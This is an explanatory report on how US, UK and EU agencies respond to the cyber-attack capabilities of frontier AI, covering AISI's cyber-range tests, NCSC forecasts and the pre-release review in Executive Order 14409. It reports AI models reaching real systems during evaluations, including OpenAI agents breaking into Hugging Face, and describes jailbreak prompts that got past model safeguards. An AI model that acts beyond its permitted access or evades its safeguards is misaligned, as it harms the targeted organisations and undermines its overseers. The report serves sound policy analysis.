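# How governments respond to cyber risk from frontier AI, and what intelligence agencies ask of AI developers

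## The agencies involved and the powers they have

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now find vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use) and write the code to exploit them. Until recently, only a small number of highly skilled people could do this. Governments began to treat the change as urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that government testers had found the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any they had assessed before. Since then, governments have issued warnings, asked to test models before release and begun to change the duties of organisations that run essential services.

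It is less clear how much damage the models have done. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had issued patches (fixes for flaws) at record rates since June, but that there had not yet been a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, though, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. So governments have been acting mainly on test results, forecasts and a handful of incidents.

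The table lists the main bodies. Of the nine, only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can fine an AI developer.

| Body | What it is | Whom it advises | Does it test AI models? | Whom it can order | Whom it can fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US signals intelligence agency | Owners and suppliers of national security systems; willing AI companies | Yes, through a classified process | Owners of national security systems | Nobody |
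| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US civilian cyber defence agency | Infrastructure operators, states, cities | Helps to design the classified process | Civilian federal agencies | Nobody |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House policy office | The President, federal agencies | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US civilian AI testing centre | Developers, federal agencies | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Nobody | Nobody |
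| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Defensive arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Any UK organisation | Reviews the design of test networks | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK civilian AI testing body | Ministers, the public | Yes, by voluntary access | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Developers, EU member states | Yes, and can demand access | Providers of general-purpose models | The same providers |
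| ENISA | EU cyber security agency | EU institutions, member states | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Five Eyes | Intelligence partnership of five countries | Anyone, through joint statements | No | Nobody | Nobody |

### The United States

The NSA intercepts foreign communications (signals intelligence) and protects national security systems, the government systems that handle classified, military or intelligence work. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's arm for operations in computer networks. The director is also the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks, according to Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon is an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

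The NSA can set binding requirements for national security systems. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use encryption designed to resist quantum computers, the Free Press Journal reported in *AI Fear*. The rule applies to private firms only as suppliers, so a company that wants to sell products for these systems must build them to the NSA's specifications.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the NSA's director the job of deciding which AI models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers choose whether to submit a model, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The NSA's AI Security Center can also help companies that want it. Horizon's examples include joint red-team exercises (staged attacks that look for weaknesses), help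 with vetting staff and work on data centre security.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most of the civilian federal government. It can issue binding operational directives, which only civilian federal agencies must follow. It can offer guidance, tools and warnings to organizations such as rural hospitals and local water companies, and it coordinates that kind of help across 16 critical infrastructure sectors. It is doubtful that CISA has the staff to do more. Horizon noted in June 2026 that CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year. The President's order gave it new work that same month.

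The Office of the National Cyber Director is much smaller, with a few dozen staff. It reportedly led much of the drafting of the order, and other agencies must consult it at nearly every step. It can therefore influence what the government decides, but it has no command over those who carry out the decisions.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to lead tests of capabilities relevant to national security, including cyber attack and biology. Despite this mandate, the order gives NIST only a consulting role in the new review scheme, and Horizon noted reports that some testing might move from CAISI to the NSA. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos but now has a leading role, running a new clearinghouse meant to coordinate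 the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Other parts of the American government do have powers to compel. The Justice Department prosecutes people who break into computers, whether or not they use AI. The Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model. This unusual step suggests that a voluntary scheme can coexist with a good deal of pressure.

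### Britain, the European Union and the Five Eyes

Britain divides the work between AISI, a civilian tester in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the NCSC, the defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Both contributed to a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network with the help of a US security firm, and that the NCSC helped to review the network's security architecture. Two OpenAI models broke in. AISI published the technical findings, and the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations what to do about them.

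AISI can do this only while the companies let it. In October 2026, it had access to major US models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the time, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised his announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

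The European Union, by contrast, started with a law. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes to it, restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has no intelligence agency of its own to inform this work about threats, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does not fill that role. ENISA advises, supports national authorities and helps to prepare certification schemes. The Cyber Resilience Act also makes it responsible for running the platform through which manufacturers report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

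The Five Eyes partnership, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, joins the intelligence agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It has no authority over companies in those countries, but its members publish joint advice. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published by the five countries' cyber security agencies, warned senior leaders that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months.

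### Why signals intelligence agencies do this work

Intelligence agencies do some of the safety testing of frontier AI, a job that would normally fall to a civilian regulator. One reason is that most Five Eyes governments already place cyber defence within their signals intelligence agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. New Zealand's NCSC (2026), which announced the joint warning in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, belongs to that country's equivalent, and Australia and Britain have the same arrangement. Of the five countries, only the United States has a large civilian agency for cyber defence, CISA, and it has been shrinking.

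Intelligence agencies are well suited to assessing the cyber skills of AI models. An agency that intercepts the communications of hostile states knows which methods they use and which defences stop them, so it can judge whether a model's new skill would help a real attacker or merely looks impressive. Its staff already hold security clearances, which matters because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system can also serve as instructions for doing it again. The necessary skills are also scarce, and Horizon credits the NSA with one of the US government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent.

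The same agencies also have a reason to keep software flaws secret. A vulnerability in a widely used program puts the agency's own country at risk, but it also gives the agency a way into other people's systems. Telling the maker allows the flaw to be fixed, but the agency then loses that access. Officials use the term "equities decision" for the choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which the NSA kept secret for years and exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

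Frontier models make that conflict more serious, because defenders can repair the flaws a model finds in bulk, while an intelligence agency can stockpile them. The NSA, whose director decides which models deserve special handling, now also has an interest in using those models itself. A national security directive of June 2026 required intelligence and defence agencies to give their personnel the most advanced models without delay (Defense One, 2026).

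OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that the evaluations should be placed under a civilian agency. They have a point, because an agency that has no use for a flaw has no reason to keep it secret. But a civilian centre without the NSA's knowledge of attackers might misjudge what it found, and the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The British arrangement looks like a reasonable compromise. AISI runs the tests and publishes results under its own name, which reduces the conflict of interest, but some conflict remains because GCHQ's defensive arm helps with the tests. None of this shows that either intelligence agency has abused early access to a model. In August 2026, Defense One still could not confirm that companies had begun to provide models through the American scheme.

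### From warning to obligation

Governments use warnings, guidance, standards and obligations to ask for the same things, such as installing patches quickly, but the consequences of refusing differ. A warning describes a danger. Guidance recommends what to do about it, and the reader may ignore it. A standard is an agreed specification that an assessor can check compliance against. An obligation carries a legal or contractual penalty for failing to comply.

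Kendall, the science secretary, and Jarvis, the security minister, mostly issued a warning, and companies could ignore their letter without breaking any rule. They told business leaders that AISI now estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight, and that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain a Cyber Essentials certificate, follow NCSC advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to potential attacks. The ministers conceded that they would recommend the same measures against conventional attacks.

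In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a rush of patches that would address decades of "technical debt", the accumulated flaws and shortcuts in old software. By December the advice was stricter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh wanted organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old system that they could not patch, scan or monitor effectively. Organisations that take two weeks to address a vulnerability still face no penalty.

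To hold Cyber Essentials certification, an organisation must install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of release, and an assessor can refuse the certificate if it does not. Certification is voluntary, with free cyber insurance as an incentive for small organisations, but customers can require it by contract. The government requires it of some of its own suppliers, and Kendall and Jarvis urged companies to do the same across their supply chains.

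Regulators can press operators to follow guidance without changing the law. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that Ofcom expected them to follow any relevant NCSC advice on frontier AI and would contact them to review their progress. Her letter created no new duty, but Ofcom already enforces the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require such operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and allow fines of up to £17 million. An operator that ignored the advice and then suffered an attack would probably have to justify that decision to Ofcom. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers say will strengthen protections for critical services, was before the House of Lords in October 2026.

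In November 2021, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 gave US federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting. This deadline did not apply to private companies. Trump's order of June 2026 called for further directives within 30 days.

Britain's more binding rules on patching set looser deadlines. The NCSC advises patching within hours, the standard allows 14 days, and the 2018 regulations give no specific deadline. This is probably sensible, because a badly tested patch can also take down a hospital's systems, and slow and poorly funded operators have to be able to meet a legal duty. But it means British law will trail well behind the threat that the NCSC describes. All of these demands also fall on the people who run computer systems. Polo noted that even the incident reporting under consideration in October might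 apply only to operators of essential services, as the "victims", and not to the companies whose AI caused the incident.

### Chronology

- 27 November 2023: the NSA, the NCSC, CISA and partners issue joint guidelines on secure AI.
- 15 April 2024: the NSA publishes guidance on deploying AI systems securely.
- Week of 6 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- 15 April 2026: Kendall and Jarvis send their open letter.
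- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 22 June 2026: the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issue their joint statement.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.
- 8 September 2026: the NSA, FBI and CISA accuse China-based companies of copying US frontier models.
- 1 December 2026: AISI publishes its hardened-network test and the NCSC issues a new warning.
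- 2 December 2026: the NSA urges a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption.

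## Measuring what AI models can do in a cyber attack

Official warnings about AI and hacking draw on three kinds of evidence. Testers run a model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. They also estimate how long a task models can finish on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need, and how fast that length is growing. Intelligence agencies study real attacks and judge what attackers will probably do next. During 2026 the test results became much more alarming, while the record of real attacks changed far less. The American government's benchmark is classified, but Britain's AISI publishes its results in some detail.

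### The length of task a model can finish

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to a summary by the science department (DSIT), *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 the model was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

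Success rates stop being useful once models solve nearly every task, so AISI also estimates a "time horizon". A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour would complete about four in five of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. The newer estimate counts from the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was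 unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. METR, a nonprofit that runs similar measurements on software engineering, found a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar result makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

The bigger problem is that AISI has been running out of hard tasks, and any time horizon longer than the longest task is an extrapolation. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still completed nearly all of the longest tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI expected success rates without the cap to be too high for any reliable estimate.

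### The Last Ones

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built its cyber ranges to measure how well models can do this. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, no one defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

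In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to complete that attack.

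Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the model's success rate doubled in a month. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so the two overlap widely. If both versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is some independent evidence that the newer version was better.

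Even a success rate of 3 in 10 can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, four attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

AISI also found that models kept making progress as it let them use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million per attempt, so a model's score depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish a range, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

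### Zero Energy

AISI had conceded in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as they had in earlier ranges. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section without login details or hints.

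GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though press accounts of AISI's report do not give its number of attempts.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
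|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Number of attempts not reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
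| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Here the small sample matters much less. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the upper end of its interval would be 71%, below the lower end for GPT-6 Astra. So the gap between the generations is real, at least on this network. But all of these runs took place on the same network, and we can't infer from a perfect score there how often the models would succeed on a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, in the comparison described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but then failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

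Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation of the same two generations on real software and hardware, suggests a steadier improvement than the leap from none to all. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are probably rough. A range that counts only complete takeovers can make steady progress look sudden, because a model that gets most of the way scores the same as one that fails at the start.

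GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reported. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached "Critical", the company's label for models that can independently develop and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets.

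AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

### What the tests leave out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The public gets a more restricted product. *Path to Astra* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one in twelve requests to Astra still got through, and an attacker can try again, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on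 those it considers risky. AISI reported in 2025 that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so was taking longer.

Zero Energy also had no security staff. In the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, a team watching the network would have had 15 hours to notice the intruder and shut it out. No one knows how often such a team would have succeeded. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

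A set-up error also weakened the test by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but provides much less evidence about whether they could get in. AISI plans to fix the error and test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

Some of the simplifications made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off a built-in Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other simplifications probably made it harder, because the network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a large organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. The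 network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and it's hard to say whether that made it easier or harder to attack.

AISI regards its results as a minimum. The models had no internet access, and they could have performed better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That is a serious omission, because a criminal is currently more likely to work with a model than to leave it running unattended for 15 hours.

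Safeguards matter less once a similar model is available with open weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run it without the developer's restrictions. Haigh wrote that open-weight models were trailing the frontier by four to six months, and he expected them to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That forecast is uncertain. AISI had warned in July that the shrinking gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps, and The Decoder reported a wider gap on cyber ranges than on short tasks. A delay of a few months beyond Haigh's estimate would give defenders more time but would not change the advice.

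### What attackers have done so far

The NCSC's record of real incidents, however, shows no sign of a surge. Between September 2025 and August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In the previous year's review, the NCSC counted 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. On these figures, incidents fell by about a fifth and nationally significant ones by about three-fifths, in a year when the models' cyber skills improved faster than ever. The NCSC may have changed how it counts, so I hesitate to conclude that attacks became rarer.

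Attackers' methods were also familiar. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote access services. The NCSC saw attackers using AI, but this did not enable any new class of attack, according to techUK, the technology industry's trade body, in its summary of the review, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The 2025 review had similarly found that state-backed groups were using AI to support and partly automate their campaigns, but not yet to innovate in significant ways, CPO Magazine reported.

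This is good evidence about the recent past, but it has two weaknesses. The NCSC can count only the AI use it detects, and a login with a stolen password looks much the same in a network's records whether a person or a model made it. The review year also ended on 31 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the incident figures cannot show what attackers do with models of that strength.

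Reports from the autumn suggest that AI-assisted attacks may be increasing, but they don't measure a rise. At the launch of the review on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. His best recent example was a set of flaws known as PHP2Shell, over which the NCSC had sent 110,000 notifications and alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Those alerts don't show that anyone exploited the flaws. In early December, Engadget reported one case in which an AI-powered hack had put some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days, but it didn't explain what part AI had played.

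### How the NCSC states its forecasts

The NCSC's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Its analysts use a fixed vocabulary, the "probability yardstick" of Britain's intelligence profession, in which each phrase stands for a range:

- remote chance: up to 5%
- highly unlikely: 10–20%
- unlikely: 25–35%
- realistic possibility: 40–50%
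- likely: 55–75%
- highly likely: 80–90%
- almost certain: 95% or more

In November 2026 the agency published the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028. The annual review, released the same month, judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. On the yardstick, that means a probability of 80–90%. The phrase doesn't indicate how many attacks there would be or how much harm they would do, so a single failed attempt at one hospital could make the forecast correct.

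Horne argued that the danger came from AI letting attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, though AI had not created new ways to attack. This was consistent with the incident record. If he is right, the absence of new kinds of attack offers little comfort, because the damage would come from a larger number of familiar attacks.

### The 2025 assessment and what followed

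An earlier assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), gives some idea of how accurate these forecasts are, because most of the period it covers has now passed.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones | Highly likely (80–90%) | Correct so far, on the NCSC's incident record |
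| There would be a technical surprise | Likely (55–75%) | Correct: models solved Zero Energy earlier than AISI had predicted |
| Critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Unsettled |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks would be developed by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Achieved in simulation; disputable in the real world |
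| Everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Still looks remote: the NCSC expects poorly resourced organisations to fall behind |

The judgement on automation is the most open to question. The NCSC expected skilled people to "remain in the loop", but there were none in the loop on Zero Energy. OpenAI's agents had also broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July. Whether the break-in counts against the judgement depends on what "advanced" means, and on whether a forecast about hostile attackers should cover an accident during a test. Even if it does count, one miss would not discredit the method, since events with a probability of 25–35% should happen about three times in ten.

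The assessment was less accurate about who would benefit. It predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states with the necessary money, data and expertise could make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations. Nineteen months later, a commercial model could take over a hardened test network for $168. The main barriers for an ordinary criminal are now the developer's safeguards and the target's defenders, rather than the lack of a state's budget.

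### From test result to official warning

The NCSC compares test results with what it knows about British networks before it issues a warning. On 1 December, AISI claimed only that the models could take over a simulated network. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh went further, saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

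That step rests on the NCSC's experience of how badly many organisations protect themselves, which outsiders can't check. It is plausible, given that Haigh rated the test network above many real ones. But "perhaps likely" isn't a phrase on the yardstick, and "some share" could mean 1% of networks or 40%, so readers can't turn the statement into a number or tell later whether it was wrong.

The formal assessments, by contrast, begin as intelligence, and the government decides when to release a public version. In May 2025 Pat McFadden, then the cabinet minister responsible, told the NCSC's annual conference that "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. Officials may reveal parts of a judgement earlier. By June 2026 the NCSC was already warning that attackers would likely use AI to exploit old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind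 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC published the new assessment five months later.

Exaggeration can enter at each stage. Kendall and Jarvis said that the capabilities of frontier models double every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of tasks in a narrow set of cyber tests. Over a year, doubling every four months means eightfold growth instead of sixfold, though the ministers may have had a newer internal figure. In December, the headline of Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) used the fastest of 12 runs, when the median run took three times as long. Mathur's article opened by describing Zero Energy as a weakly defended network, which is how AISI described The Last Ones.

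If the warnings were overstated, incident numbers would stay flat as capable models spread, and attackers would keep using the same few routes at the same pace. Flat numbers could also mean that organisations had heeded the warnings and improved their defences. One way to tell the difference would be to compare organisations that followed the NCSC's advice with similar ones that didn't. If those that ignored the advice suffered no more break-ins, the threat was probably smaller than officials had claimed.

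So far, forecasts have mostly underestimated what models can do. AISI's estimate of the doubling time was too long, and its prediction for Zero Energy proved wrong within the year. The timing of official publications adds to the risk of a late warning. The ministers' letter came eight days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy result was published almost three months after the model's release. Formal assessments are slower still. The first in the series, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024, and the next two followed after gaps of 16 and 18 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that a model can finish grows about fourteenfold in 18 months. Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025. The clearest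 sign of a late warning would be an investigation that traced a real attack to an ability that AISI had measured months earlier but that the NCSC had not yet told anyone to prepare for.

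## Reviewing models before release in the United States

Governments usually warn about a new model after its developer has started selling it. If government testers can see the model earlier, hospitals, banks and power companies have a chance to fix their systems before attackers get it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for this pre-release access. The White House has not published the framework that puts the order into practice, so outsiders know about the scheme only from the order, press reports and remarks by AI developers.

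### What section 3 provides

Under the text the White House published, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a framework for dealing with developers. They also had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and NIST, among others.

The benchmark assesses a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision and must consult several other officials, but doesn't need their agreement. The sentence that gives the director this power literally refers to the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover the designation of individual models as well. Under that reading, the same official sets the standard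 and applies it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access to it, and they can then choose together which outside organisations get the model early. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing the full assessment of its own model.

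Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These conditions matter because an unreleased model is valuable to thieves and the NSA could use a strong model in its own operations. But the order lists only the subjects the rules must cover. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* pointed out that the order left the safeguards for model weights and trade secrets to be worked out later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

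"Access" could mean that testers use the model through the same interface as a customer, receive a version with its safeguards removed, or examine the underlying system. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI* reported that the length of reviews and access to underlying systems were still unresolved in August.

Section 3(c) bars the government from using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to delay the release. The clause doesn't limit powers the government holds under other laws.

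### The 30-day window

Under the order, the window for government access is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model early, usually to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Much of the reporting wrongly describes the window as up to 30 days before public release. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described government access for up to 30 days "before release", in an article about sharing models before they reach the public.

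If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest. If the public release followed on 1 November, the agencies would have had the model for two months, assuming they kept access while the partners used it. If the developer didn't hand over the model until 20 September, the agencies would have 11 days with it before the partners joined them. That would still be consistent with the order, because 30 days is a maximum.

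The order sets no minimum gap between the release to partners and the public release. A developer could give its partners the model on 1 October and sell it to everyone on 2 October, which would leave a hospital one day to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. The order also doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage. Presumably the 30 days would then end at the public release.

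### Who gets a model early

Anthropic had already tried this approach before Trump signed the order. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Section 3 of the order gives the government a part in choosing the partners. There is a good case for this, since a developer may not know which water company or regional bank most needs help. Another part directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models.

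But early access is worth money, and the order contains no criteria for granting it. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access through the government's process. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argued that unpublished criteria would shut out researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups with no standing to negotiate. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported a similar fear that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

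No one has shown that officials have picked partners for political reasons, but that risk looks like one of the easier weaknesses to fix. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners based on what an organisation does, and the government could do that without revealing anything about the benchmark.

### Voluntary or mandatory

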